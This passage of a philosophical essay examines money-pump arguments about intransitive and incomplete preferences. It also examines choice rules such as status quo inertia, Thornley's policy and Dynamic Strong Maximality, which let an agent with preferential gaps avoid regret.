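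Backward induction is less helpful when the gap comes last. In the earlier tree, where the choice between X and Z is the second one, the agent has to start reasoning from the gap, and it can't predict what it will do there. Transitivity would solve this problem, since the agent would prefer X at the last square, but it is not the only solution. Petersen (2024), in the abstract of a talk at Oxford, reports that maximality with backward induction does not guarantee consistent choices over time even if preferences are acyclic, but that another choice rule guarantees it without requiring transitivity. So if an agent can foresee its choices, a better choice rule can prevent some of the regret that transitivity would prevent. In the chain case, where the agent meets unforeseen options, no choice rule can help once it has picked Z, because every option still open to it leads to regret.

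Small payments turn this regret into a loss of money. Suppose a penny or two is too little to change the agent's preferences along the chain, so it prefers X less two cents to Y less one cent, and Y less one cent to Z. Given a choice between X and Z, it picks Z. It then accepts an offer to trade Z and a penny for Y, followed by an offer to trade Y and another penny for X. It ends up with X, which it could have chosen at the start, but is two cents poorer. This money pump is non-forcing because the initial choice of Z was arbitrary, though the agent's preferences require both trades.

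An agent that foresees both offers avoids the loss, because it knows that picking Z would leave it with X less two cents, and so it picks X. If an agent doesn't foresee them and takes the loss, its ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because by the result above, an equally ignorant agent with transitive strict preferences can always avoid such a loss. Full foresight is also a weak basis for dismissing the problem, since few agents in practice know every trade they will be offered.

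### Paying to avoid options

Oddly, foresight can also make the agent seem to pay a penny to avoid having more options. Suppose that X costs a penny at the first choice, and that the agent knows picking Z will lead to the same two offers as before. Picking Z would then leave it with X less two cents, so it pays the penny for X. Without the later offers, the choice is between X less one cent and Z. The agent has a gap between these, so it may well pick Z. It therefore sometimes picks Z when no offers follow, but never when Z would bring two further trades that it would gladly accept.

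People sometimes pay to have fewer options. A negotiator may want to be unable to accept a low offer, so that the other side won't make one. This works because it changes someone else's behaviour. But in the trading example nobody is reacting to the agent, and the extra trades can't hurt it unless it accepts them.

Still, the agent suffers no loss and has no regret, with or without the later trades. With them, it could end with X less one cent, X less two cents, Y less one cent, or Z. It ends with X less one cent and prefers none of the others to it. Without them, it ends with X less one cent or with Z, and it prefers neither to the other.

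An agent with the only coherent extension of these preferences would also pay the penny for X, whether or not the later trades were available, so the penny is not a price of being intransitive. The two agents behave differently only when the later trades are unavailable, because only the agent with the gap might then take Z. If something is wrong with that agent, it shows up in this simple choice, where the agent pays nothing.

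The problem seems to be how the trades change the agent's treatment of Z. The agent would accept each trade willingly, but together the trades make it reject a branch it would otherwise have been willing to take. Transitive strict preferences rule this out for the same reason that they leave the agent a way to avoid regret. Suppose an agent trades up from Z to some final option F, and prefers an alternative P to F. It prefers F to Z, so by transitivity it also prefers P to Z, and it would have chosen P over Z even without the trades.

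This is a reason to want transitive preferences, because it's hard to see why a series of improvements should make a branch less attractive. But someone who thinks that only a sure loss can show preferences to be irrational can consistently reject this reason.

### Gustafsson's pump for acyclic preferences

The pump above works only if the agent doesn't foresee the trades. Another strategy is to show that acyclic but intransitive preferences commit an agent to a cycle of strict preferences elsewhere, and then to exploit that cycle.

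Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and is indifferent between X and Z. It starts with Z, pays a dollar to swap it for Y, and pays another dollar to swap Y for X. An exploiter then offers it a dollar to go back to Z. Since it's indifferent between X and Z, it should accept, which leaves it with Z and a dollar less than it began with. This argument doesn't work if the agent has a preferential gap between X and Z instead, because it may still have no preference between them when a dollar is added to Z. Even with indifference, the argument assumes transitivity. The agent prefers Z with a dollar to Z alone, and is indifferent between Z alone and X, but this implies a preference for Z with a dollar over X only if its preferences are transitive.

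In 2010 Gustafsson proposed a method that doesn't need the bonus. It relies on a dominance principle for lotteries, which here are prospects whose outcomes depend on which of several states of the world is actual. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one lottery to another if it finds the first lottery's outcome at least as good in every state and strictly prefers it in at least one. Consider three lotteries over the same three options.

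| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

The agent prefers the first lottery's outcome to the second's in states 1 and 2, and is indifferent in state 3, so by dominance it should prefer the first lottery to the second. In the same way, it should prefer the second to the third, and the third to the first. This is a cycle of strict preferences, although the agent's preferences among X, Y and Z contain no such cycle. If the three states are equally likely, all three lotteries give exactly the same chances of X, Y and Z. The method also works for preferences like the coffee drinker's, with X ∼ Y, Y ∼ Z and Z ≻ X.

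The argument does not work for the chain case. In state 3, the first lottery gives Z and the second gives X, and the agent has a preferential gap between them. It therefore doesn't find Z at least as good as X, so the dominance principle does not apply and no cycle follows. Someone who already accepts completeness can still use the argument to rule out indifference between X and Z.

One could try to extend the argument to gaps by relaxing the principle, so that an agent should prefer a lottery if its outcome is better in some state and worse in none. The chain case would then produce a cycle, because a gap in state 3 would no longer matter, but the souring case would produce one too. With A, A− and B in place of X, Y and Z, the first lottery gives A in state 1 and the second gives A−. The agent has a gap between their outcomes in the other two states, so it should prefer the first lottery.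 For the same reason, it should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first.

The preferences in the souring case are transitive, so the relaxed principle can't support transitivity in particular. The principle produces a cycle for any agent with a preferential gap that remains when one option is slightly improved. Such an agent has good reason to reject the principle, because a slight gain in one state does not obviously outweigh differences in the other two states that the agent can't compare.

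## The regret that transitivity does not prevent

An agent with transitive preferences can always avoid regret if it is free to keep what it has, but its preferences don't guarantee that it will. In the souring case, two swaps are enough to leave it worse off, and neither goes against its preferences.

Suppose the woman choosing between law and music has an offer of a legal job, A. An orchestra then offers her a place, B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so maximality permits her to choose B. She does, and the law firm hires someone else. A second firm then offers her the same work at a slightly lower salary, A−. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so maximality permits her to switch again. She has regret if she switches, because she prefers A to A− and could have kept A, but not if she stays with the orchestra. Her preferences are transitive, since her only preference among the three options is for A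 over A−.

Knowing about the second offer in advance doesn't rule out the first switch. Suppose she foresees that she would toss a coin between B and A−. Joining the orchestra then gives her an even chance of B or A−, and she has to compare this gamble with A. She prefers A to A− but doesn't find A at least as good as B, so the ordinary dominance principle for lotteries doesn't require her to prefer A to the gamble. The relaxed principle would require it, but anyone with her preferences who followed that principle would have cyclic preferences.

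### The chance of regret

Suppose she tosses a fair coin at each offer, and is offered the lower-paid job, A−, only if she has given up A. She keeps A half the time, ends with B a quarter of the time, and ends with A− a quarter of the time, so her chance of regret is 1/4.

If she faces ten separate problems of this kind and tosses new coins each time, she has about a 94% chance of regret in at least one, because her chance of avoiding it in all ten is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. On average, she will have regret in 2.5 of them. Three problems are enough to make regret in at least one more likely than not.

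These figures depend on how she makes her arbitrary choices, and her preferences permit different ways of making them. If she accepted each offer with a probability of only 10%, her chance of regret would be 1% in a single problem and about 10% over ten. If she gave up what she had only for something she preferred, the chance would be zero.

If she decides by tossing a fair coin, an exploiter who makes each offer only once will fail three times out of four, but one who can repeat offers does better. Suppose he makes ten offers. He offers B for A until she accepts, then A− for B until she accepts, and she tosses a new coin each time. She avoids regret only if she accepts at most one of the ten offers, which has a probability of 11/1024, so her chance of regret is almost 99%. The pump is still non-forcing, since she could refuse every offer, but that does little to protect an agent that treats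 each offer as a fresh arbitrary choice. Such an agent would be much safer if it tossed a coin once and kept to the result.

### Why transitivity cannot block it

Transitivity derives new preferences from ones the agent already has. The agent swaps A for B because it doesn't prefer A to B, and then swaps B for A− because it doesn't prefer B to A−. No chain of preferences links A to B or B to A−, so transitivity doesn't imply a preference that would prevent either swap.

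If the agent may make any swap that doesn't go against its preferences, preventing this regret requires a condition that economists call negative transitivity. Under this condition, if the agent doesn't prefer X to Y and doesn't prefer Y to Z, then it doesn't prefer X to Z. The agent therefore never prefers an option it gave up earlier to the one it has now, however many of these swaps it makes.

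But negative transitivity is a much stronger condition than transitivity. It implies that if the agent prefers A to A−, then for any third option B, it must prefer either A to B or B to A−. So no option can have a gap with both A and A−. This rules out every gap that remains when one of the options is made slightly worse, and Gustafsson counts a supposed gap as indifference if every slight worsening of either option removes it. So for practical purposes, negative transitivity requires complete preferences.

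### Three claims that conflict

Philosophers usually discuss the souring case in terms of which option is better, rather than which one the agent prefers. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, bases his version on a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. On the first day, the student can stay (B in the souring case) or travel by a fairly safe route (A), and he stays. By the next day the safer route has closed. He can now stay or travel by a more dangerous route (A−), and he leaves. Neither route is better or worse than staying, so he never chooses the worse of his two options. Yet he takes the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one, and he clearly ought not to have chosen the dangerous route if he had been offered all three options at once.

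The puzzle arises because three plausible claims conflict:

- Each of the two choices is permissible.
- If every choice in a series is permissible, so is the series.
- It is irrational to end up with A− through a series of choices in which one could have had A.

One response is to keep all three and deny that such options exist. Peterson (2007) takes this approach in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, using a money pump to argue against the view that two options can be "on a par", a relation supposedly distinct from one being better than the other and from their being equally good. (He is not the Petersen who wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.) His central premise is that value guides choice. One may not choose the less valuable of two options, but one may choose either if they are equally valuable or on a par. Peterson shows that someone who accepts this and a few other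 plausible premises can be money-pumped if some options are on a par.

The corresponding response for preferences would be to require completeness, and Gustafsson argues for that in *Money-Pump Arguments* by constructing a forcing version of the pump. The non-forcing version supports this drastic conclusion less strongly, because it shows that an agent with preference gaps can do badly if it chooses freely at every step, and we could blame the free choice instead of the gaps.

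### Is each choice permissible?

Ruth Chang, the main defender of parity, denies that each choice is permissible given the agent's other choices. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), she argues that someone who has chosen B over A must not then choose A− over B, though that choice would have been permissible without the earlier one. Equally good options need no such restriction, because however often a person swaps among them, she ends with something as good as what she started with.

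On this view, two people with the same preferences and the same two offers can be permitted to do different things. The woman who gave up the better-paid legal job may not leave the orchestra for the worse-paid one, but a colleague who never had the better offer may, because only the woman would complete a series of choices that leaves her worse off than when it began. This difference looks odd if only the future matters, since neither of them can get the better-paid job any more.

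The philosopher Joshua Gert, whom Chang criticises, offers a reason why an earlier choice should restrict a later one. He represents the value of an option by a range of numbers, any of which a person may rationally assign to it. Suppose the range is 6 to 7 for A, 4 to 5 for A−, and 3 to 9 for B. A is better than A− because its whole range is higher, but B's range overlaps both. A woman who chooses B over A treats B as worth at least 6. If she then chooses A− over B, she treats B as worth at most 5. Gert requires her to avoid this kind of inconsistency.

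Gert's explanation works well if she chose the orchestra because she decided that music was worth more to her, but less well if she tossed a coin, since an arbitrary choice doesn't assign B any particular value. Chang objects that Gert simply adds the restriction as a free-floating constraint, while defenders of parity treat it as part of valuing such options properly. But Chang too defends the restriction by pointing to the bad result it prevents. Someone who wonders what is wrong with the second choice, apart from its result, may not find her answer much more satisfying than Gert's.

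Chang also limits her account to options that are on a par. If two options are incomparable, she thinks that reason can't determine which to choose, and that a pump involving them is a different puzzle. We can't tell from an agent's preferences alone which case we are dealing with, because parity and incomparability would both appear as a gap. Her restriction would protect the agent from regret either way.

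Chang's later work suggests another reason to refuse A−, which Broome develops. She thinks people can create reasons for themselves by making commitments. If the student commits to his mother on the first day, staying may become better than both routes to Britain, and he would then be wrong to leave on the second day. But Broome points out that the value of staying may still be too hard to compare with the value of leaving, even after such a commitment. Chang also accepts that a person can drift into a decision without committing. Commitment therefore helps only some of the agents who face the problem.

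### If the gap is vagueness

Broome also denies that both choices are permissible, but for a different reason. He distinguishes hard from soft incommensurateness. In the hard kind, it is definitely true that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. In the soft kind, it is vague which option is better, much as it is vague whether France is a large country. He argues that value contains only the soft kind.

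Broome assumes that a vague claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, meaning every acceptable way of making the vague term precise. In the souring case, the sharpenings correspond to the five coherent extensions of the agent's preferences. Broome also assumes that when value alone determines what someone ought to do, she ought not to choose the worse of two options. With these assumptions, we can check each sharpening for mistakes.

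| Where B ranks | Is choosing B over A a mistake? | Is choosing A− over B a mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above A | no | yes |
| Level with A | no | yes |
| Between A and A− | yes | yes |
| Level with A− | yes | no |
| Below A− | yes | no |

Every row contains at least one mistake, so someone who makes both choices has definitely done something impermissible. But neither column contains only mistakes, so we usually can't say which choice it was. Transitive preferences ensure that each arbitrary choice agrees with at least one coherent extension, but they didn't help here because no single extension agrees with both choices.

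Broome thinks this view also explains why the student should be more inclined to stay on the second day than on the first. Staying is a mistake on the first day if B ranks below A, but on the second day only if B ranks below A−. With hard incommensurateness there would be no such difference, because staying would be neither better nor worse than leaving on either day. Broome considers this the underlying reason other solutions fail.

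Broome's solution is convincing if the agent's gaps reflect vagueness about which option is better. If the woman is trying to find the better career and it is vague which one that is, her two switches can't both be right. The solution is less convincing for an agent that has compared the options and definitely prefers neither, which is what a gap means in the souring case. Such an agent has no hidden or vague ranking that its choices could violate. Broome's argument is about betterness and doesn't show that preferences must have the same structure.

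It also gives the student little help on the second day. Luke Elson, whose unpublished argument Broome discusses, thinks we can derive a definite prohibition from the premise that the student ought not to both stay on the first day and take the dangerous route on the second. Elson concludes that once the student has stayed and can't undo it, he ought not to take the dangerous route.

Broome finds the premise plausible, though it doesn't follow from his own assumptions. He objects that it may stop being true after an irrevocable first choice, even though the student ought to avoid the pair of choices while both are still open to him. If Broome is right, the student who then leaves has certainly acted wrongly on one of the two days, but we can't infer that he ought to have stayed on the second. Chang's restriction is more useful to an agent that wants to avoid regret, since it requires the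 agent to refuse A− while refusing can still make a difference.

### Can permissible choices form an irrational series?

One can accept that each choice is permissible and still condemn the series. Chrisoula Andreou, in *Choosing Well* (2023), defends judging a series of choices as a whole as well as choice by choice. In the souring case, this means denying that a series of permissible choices is always permissible. Similarly, smoking thousands of cigarettes can be foolish even if no single one noticeably affects the smoker's health.

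This has the advantage that we don't have to find fault with either of the woman's switches. Leaving law for music was reasonable, and leaving music for law was also reasonable, considered alone. She went wrong by making both switches, which cost her some salary.

But she also has to decide what to do when the second firm makes its offer. If taking A− would complete an irrational series, that seems to be a reason not to take it. If the reason is decisive, she is no longer permitted to take A−, and Andreou's view gives the same advice as Chang's. If it isn't decisive, she is permitted to knowingly complete a series that she ought to avoid. The first option seems better, since it makes little sense to criticise her for the series yet permit the only step that produces it. The two views would then differ mainly in their explanations, because Andreou's starts with the whole series and Chang's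 with the second choice.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, as Broome describes his view, locates the conflict in preferences instead. Rabinowicz thinks that when neither of two options is better and they are not equally good, a person may typically prefer either one. So the student may prefer staying to the safer route, or he may prefer the dangerous route to staying. But he may not have both preferences, because he must also prefer the safer route to the dangerous one, and the three preferences would form a cycle.

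Broome asks why cyclic preferences are impermissible. If the answer is that they lead to money pumps, the explanation is circular, because a money pump raises the same puzzle as the student's case, in which two apparently permissible choices had a bad result. Broome considers other answers, including Rabinowicz's suggestion that to prefer one option is to favour it more strongly than the other. "More strongly than" can't form a cycle, so on this account neither can preferences. But then the student never has cyclic preferences, and he must either have acted against his preferences or changed them overnight. Acting against them would be an accident, and people are often allowed to change their minds.

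Rabinowicz's solution is also harder to apply to an agent that chooses arbitrarily. The woman who tosses a coin between law and music doesn't acquire a preference for whichever the coin selects. She can end up with A− without ever having preferred B to A or A− to B. Her preferences are transitive, and therefore acyclic, the whole time.

### Is the series irrational?

The remaining option, Broome's own solution in 2001, is to accept the bad result and deny that it shows any irrationality. Broome held that the student does nothing wrong, although in practice the student may have some protection from the bad result. When he decides to stay with his mother, he forms an intention to do so, and intentions tend to persist until people carry them out. If his intention persists, he will refuse the dangerous route.

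In the same essay, *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001), Broome argued that intending to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. If the student's intention gave him a reason to stay, that reason might outweigh the case for the dangerous route and make leaving on the second day a mistake. Without such a reason, his intention can't make it wrong to leave, though it can still cause him to stay.

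By 2013 Broome had come to hold that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. If the student thoughtlessly accepts the dangerous route, his second choice is not permissible after all. But if he reconsiders and then leaves, he does nothing irrational. This requirement protects an agent that chooses carelessly more than one that thinks about every offer, which is odd if the aim is to avoid loss.

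Brian Hedden denies more generally that a series of choices, each rational at the time, can show an agent to be irrational. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), he argues that what rationality requires of someone at a given time depends only on what she is like at that time. In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2015), he applies a similar approach to agents whose choices foreseeably leave them worse off. At any one moment, an agent can only decide what to do then, so the whole series is never one of its options. On this view, the woman's two switches are like trades made by two successive managers of a firm. If the first trades A for B and the second trades B for A−, the firm has lost something, but neither manager need have been irrational.

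This is a reasonable defence of the second manager, who never had the chance to keep A. It also avoids making what is permissible now depend on past choices, which no one can change. But an agent that tosses a coin at each step will have regret in a quarter of these problems, and on Hedden's view it may be perfectly rational each time, even if it knows the odds. Someone who expects rationality to help an agent do well by its own preferences will want a stronger requirement.

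The comparison with two people is also weaker when a single agent can see both choices from the start. The woman may have considerable influence over her later self, whereas the first manager may have none over her successor. She can join the orchestra without risking regret if she can decide at the outset to turn down any worse-paid legal job and can rely on herself to keep to that decision.

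## Choice rules that avoid the remaining regret

In the souring case, an agent can avoid regret without adding any preferences if it has a suitable rule for choosing when its preferences don't settle the choice. But some natural rules make things worse, such as settling each gap by a second criterion. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, describe a person who judges alternatives by fairness and turns to efficiency only if fairness doesn't rank them. Suppose A is a fairer tax than A−, but fairness doesn't rank either against B. Suppose also that A− is more efficient than B, and B is more efficient than A. Although both criteria are transitive, this person swaps A for B and then B for A−, because each swap increases efficiency, and then swaps A− for A because A is fairer, which returns her to where she began.

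If she went by fairness alone, she could refuse the first two swaps. Her second criterion, efficiency, requires her to make them, so an exploiter who charges a small fee for each swap can count on her to accept. She would avoid the problem if she first used fairness to eliminate A− from the full list, and then used efficiency to choose between A and B. So to prevent regret, a rule has to use more than a comparison of the two options on offer. It might also use which of them the agent already has, what the agent turned down earlier, or where its choices could lead.

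### Keeping what one has

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed that people with incomplete preferences show inertia, meaning they stay with the status quo unless they strictly prefer an alternative. Under this rule, if the woman choosing between law and music has the better-paid legal job, A, she turns down the orchestra, B, so she never faces the choice between B and A−. If she starts in the orchestra, she turns down A−.

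Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, reviews the evidence that people behave in this way. Behavioural economists usually explain it by letting a person's preferences change with what she owns. The woman is then in effect one agent as a lawyer and another as a musician, and we can't judge whether changing careers made her better or worse off. Mandler instead proposes that her preferences stay the same but are incomplete. Gerasimou (2015) also derives status quo bias from a single preference relation that does not depend on the status quo. This relation is acyclic and usually incomplete. If it is complete, his model reduces to ordinary rational choice.

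An agent that maintains the status quo may seem to have intransitive preferences. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that such choices can be rational because the agent never ends up worse off. Suppose we watch the woman make three choices. When she has B, she refuses A. When she has A−, she refuses B but accepts A. If we took each choice to reveal a preference, we would conclude that she finds A− at least as good as B, finds B at least as good as A, and prefers A to A−. These preferences would violate even Suzumura consistency. But an exploiter could profit from the apparent cycle only by getting her to swap A for B and then B for A−, and she would refuse both swaps.

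Inertia allows swaps only to strictly preferred options, so acyclic preferences are enough to keep the agent from ending with something worse than it started with. Bossert and Suzumura's *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (2007) studies a looser standard, under which an agent may choose anything it finds at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo. An agent that makes a series of swaps under this standard, with each new option becoming the next reference, needs Suzumura consistency for the same protection, as the coffee drinker's trades showed.

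But an agent can end up better off than it started and still have regret. In the chain case, an agent that has Z keeps it when offered X. If Y appears after X is no longer available, the agent swaps Z for Y, although it could have had X. This cannot happen if strict preference is transitive. The rule in the avoidability proof is a form of inertia that also requires the agent to move only to a maximal option among those available.

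Inertia can also make an agent miss a gain that she can reach only by first swapping between options with a gap between them. Suppose the woman has the lower-paid legal job, A−, and the better-paid one, A, is as the orchestra's lawyer and open only to its players. To get A, she must first swap A− for B. She has a gap between A− and B, so she keeps A−. She has regret, even if she knew from the start that joining the orchestra would lead to A. The avoidability proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that new options become available whatever the agent has.

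Finally, an agent may have no status quo to keep. If the woman is unemployed and can either take A or wait for a choice between A− and B, inertia prevents regret only if we treat A as her status quo.

### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy that leaves the agent freer to change course. The agent will not choose any option that it strictly disprefers to one it turned down earlier. Under this policy, the woman may swap A for B. When the second firm offers her A−, she must refuse, because she turned down A and prefers it to A−. She will refuse however often the firm repeats the offer, so the exploiter with ten offers to make can't lead her to regret.

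Thornley's policy also works in the chain case if Y comes first. The agent passes up Y to choose between X and Z. The policy then rules out Z, because the agent prefers Y to Z, so the agent takes X whether or not it prefers X to Z.

If Y comes last, Thornley's policy conflicts with the agent's present preferences. Suppose the agent picks Z over X, and then Y unexpectedly becomes available. The policy rules out Y, because the agent turned down X and prefers X to Y. The agent will regret either choice, but the policy requires it to keep Z, even though it prefers Y to Z and could switch freely. If the agent also follows maximality, which rules out Z, it has no permissible choice.

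This conflict doesn't arise if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, because the policy then never prevents the agent from making an improvement. Suppose the agent doesn't prefer any option it has turned down to its current one. By the reasoning in the avoidability proof, it also doesn't prefer any of them to an improvement on its current option.

Transitivity also reduces how much the agent has to remember. If the agent has turned down A and B and prefers A to B, it can forget B, because anything worse than B is also worse than A. The woman needs to remember only the highest legal salary and the highest musical salary that she has turned down. By contrast, an agent with the preferences in the chain case could not forget Y after turning down X and Y, because its preference for Y over Z is its only reason to refuse Z.

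Thornley's policy needs an exception for options that disappear. Suppose the woman gives up A for the orchestra, and then the orchestra closes. Her only remaining options are A− and a legal job with an even lower salary. She prefers A to both, so the policy, taken literally, rules out both, but she should obviously take A−.

Thornley derives his policy from a more general one, the Caprice rule. Several utility functions represent the agent's preferences, each ranking all the options by assigning them numbers. The agent prefers one option to another if every function ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If some functions rank the first option higher and others rank the second higher, the agent has a gap between them. The agent must not make a series of trades if it prefers the result of another available series, and it may choose arbitrarily among the series that remain.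 Because it compares whole series, it would not miss the job as the orchestra's lawyer, since keeping A− has a worse result than joining the orchestra and then taking A.

Preferences under the Caprice rule are always transitive, so the rule doesn't show that an agent can do without transitivity. If every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z. An agent with such preferences would prefer X to Z from the start, so it could never be in the chain case.

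### Planning ahead

A third approach is to choose among plans for the whole decision tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as one in which each choice seems to serve a person's concerns well but the series does not.

A naive agent chooses an acceptable plan from all those still available and takes the first step. At the next square it chooses again from the remaining plans, so it may change course. A sophisticated agent first predicts what it would do at later squares and considers only plans it would carry out. A resolute agent, as the philosopher Edward McClennen described it in 1990, adopts a plan at the start and follows it even if it later prefers to do something else.

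In the souring case, a naive agent that chooses only by maximality may set out for B and then pick A−. A sophisticated agent has trouble predicting its own choice because its preferences permit either option at the second square. A resolute agent avoids this problem by adopting a plan that leads to A or B, since it prefers A to A−, and carrying it out.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), that is meant to give naive and sophisticated agents the same protection. It adapts Bradley's Strong Maximality to decision trees and has two clauses:

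- (a) The plan must be acceptable now, which means that Strong Maximality permits it among the plans still available.
- (b) Among the plans that satisfy (a), the agent must pick one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier.

At the second square of the souring case, A− and B both satisfy (a), and clause (b) is supposed to block A−. Comparing only the remaining plans would block neither, because the agent never preferred B to A−. It preferred A to A−, but A is no longer available. For DSM to give the protection that Petersen claims, clause (b) has to refer back to the first square, when every plan was still available. If Strong Maximality permitted any of the currently acceptable plans then, the agent must follow one of those it permitted. It permitted B but not A−, so the agent takes B.

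In the chain case, suppose again that the agent can take Y or go on to a choice between X and Z. With all three available, Strong Maximality permits only X, so the agent goes on. At the second square, both X and Z satisfy clause (a), but clause (b) rules out Z. The agent therefore avoids regret without preferring X to Z.

This works in any tree that the agent knows in advance. Suppose the agent starts with a plan that leads to F, which Strong Maximality permits among all the outcomes in the tree. As the agent moves through the tree, it loses access to some outcomes but never gains any. Removing options can't make Strong Maximality reject F, because doing so only removes possible reasons for eliminating F (Bradley calls this property "Set Contraction"). F therefore satisfies (a) at every square, so at least one plan always satisfies both clauses. The agent ends with F or another outcome that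 Strong Maximality permitted at the start, and either way it prefers nothing else in the tree to what it gets.

This argument doesn't rely on transitivity. Suzumura consistency is enough, because it ensures that Strong Maximality permits something at the start. The argument also works with plain maximality in place of Strong Maximality, in which case acyclic preferences are enough. So if the agent can foresee the whole tree, avoiding regret depends more on how it plans than on the structure of its preferences.

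### Petersen's six propositions

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump does either. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen gives six propositions about when an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences has these properties.

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Situation | Result |
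| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Strong Maximality, without looking ahead | Certainty | It is unexploitable |
| 2 | DSM, naive | Certainty | Its plans are consistent over time, so it is opportunistic |
| 3 | DSM, naive | Uncertainty, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it | Its plans are consistent over time |
| 4 | Strong Maximality, sophisticated | No general guarantee | It may fail to be opportunistic |
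| 5 | DSM, sophisticated | Certainty | It ends with a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | DSM, sophisticated | Uncertainty, without the condition in Proposition 3 | Its plans are consistent over time |

Proposition 1 holds even for an agent that sees only the options currently on offer. If Strong Maximality forces it to give up one option for another, a chain of weak preferences leads from the new option back to the old one. After a series of forced swaps, these chains join into a single chain from the last option back to the first. Suzumura consistency then rules out a strict preference for the first option over the last, so the agent can't have been forced into a loss. But the agent could still have regret in the souring case, because the swaps there are arbitrary.

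In Proposition 2, consistency over time means that if the agent finds a plan acceptable now, it will still find the rest of that plan acceptable later. The argument from Set Contraction establishes this. Consistency also means that if the agent finds a continuation acceptable later, it would have accepted the plan containing it at the start, which follows from clause (b).

The condition in Proposition 3 usually holds. For example, the chance that a law firm makes the woman an offer normally doesn't depend on whether she plans to accept. But suppose the firm is good at predicting who would accept and makes offers only to those people. Planning to accept then raises her chance of getting an offer, which she may want so that she can negotiate a better salary elsewhere. Once she has the offer, this reason for accepting is gone, and a naive agent may abandon the plan. As Petersen points out, an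 agent with complete preferences would have the same problem, so it doesn't count against gaps in particular.

Proposition 6 covers cases like Sequential Transparent Newcomb, devised by the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus, in which the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent stays consistent by choosing only among the plans it would actually carry out, and these may not include a better plan. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good outcome under uncertainty, since an agent that follows a sensible plan can be unlucky.

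### Why backward induction needs DSM

Proposition 4 may seem surprising, because sophisticated agents usually do better than naive ones. Ordinary backward induction can break down at a gap, so Petersen uses a splitting procedure that Rabinowicz proposed in 1995. Whenever several options are permissible at a later square, the agent splits the problem into one version for each option, in which it assumes it will choose that option. It solves each version separately and then picks its favourite solution.

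In the souring case, one version assumes that the agent will pick A− at the second square, so the agent takes A at the first. The other version assumes that the agent will pick B at the second square, so it may either take A at the first or go on to B. Neither version leads to A−. If the agent goes on, planning to take B, it has no positive reason to deviate at the second square, so it ends with B.

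This procedure can still lead to regret in the chain case. Suppose the agent first chooses between taking Z and going on to a choice between X and Y. It would choose X at the second choice, so backward induction rules out Y. The first choice is then between Z and X, and the agent may take Z because there is a preferential gap between them. It then has regret, because it could have reached Y, which it prefers to Z.

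Backward induction discards Y after comparing it only with X, although Y was also a reason to reject Z. Strong Maximality permits both X and Z when only those two remain, but permits only X when all three options are on one menu. Adding Y thus rules out one of two permissible options but not the other, which violates a property that Bradley calls "Set Expansion". Petersen explains Proposition 4 by this violation together with the local comparisons of backward induction.

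Clause (b) of DSM corrects the mistake. Z satisfies (a) when the agent compares it only with X. But Strong Maximality permits X and not Z when the agent considers every plan in the tree, including the one that leads to Y. Clause (b) therefore requires X, even though the agent would never have carried out the plan to take Y.

With transitive strict preferences, the splitting procedure can prevent this regret without clause (b). If the agent discards Y because it prefers X, and it prefers Y to Z, then it also prefers X to Z and will not take Z. An agent that knows the tree needs only one of the two, transitivity or a better choice rule, to avoid this regret.

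The benefit of weakening transitivity is less clear under uncertainty, where Petersen models the agent with precise probabilities and a set of functions that measure how desirable each prospect is. If the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when it scores higher on every function, its strict preferences between gambles are transitive anyway, for the same reason as under the Caprice rule. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom* (listed on PhilPeople), characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for preferences that are incomplete but transitive.

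### Can a lost option still matter?

At the second square of the souring case, DSM forbids A− because of an option that the agent can no longer have. This violates separability, the principle that what an agent ought to choose at a square depends only on what it can still reach from there. Chang's restriction on the second choice faced the same objection.

The objection is most serious for resolute choice, which may require an agent to act against its present preferences to follow an earlier plan. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*. Petersen defends DSM by pointing out that clause (b) is only a partial tie-breaking rule. It applies when several plans are already acceptable, so it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

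The term "tie-breaking" understates how much the past can affect what the agent does. Suppose the woman turned down a legal job at $60,000 for a musical one at $40,000, and a second firm now offers her a legal job at $55,000. She has to refuse, even if the firm raises its offer to $57,000 and then to $59,000. If the $55,000 offer had really tied with the musical job, the first raise would have broken the tie and she would have accepted. Her earlier choice therefore rules out a range of salaries that someone else with the same preferences could accept.

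Still, the reply is right on the important point that she doesn't prefer the legal job to her current one at any of these salaries. This separates DSM from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which someone sticks with a bad investment because of what they have already spent on it, even though they would now prefer to get out.

Thornley's policy passes the same test only if strict preferences are transitive. In the chain case with Y last, the policy makes the agent keep Z because it rejected X earlier, even though it prefers Y. The earlier choice therefore overrides a present preference rather than just breaking a tie. This doesn't prevent regret, because the agent will have regret whether it keeps Z or takes Y.

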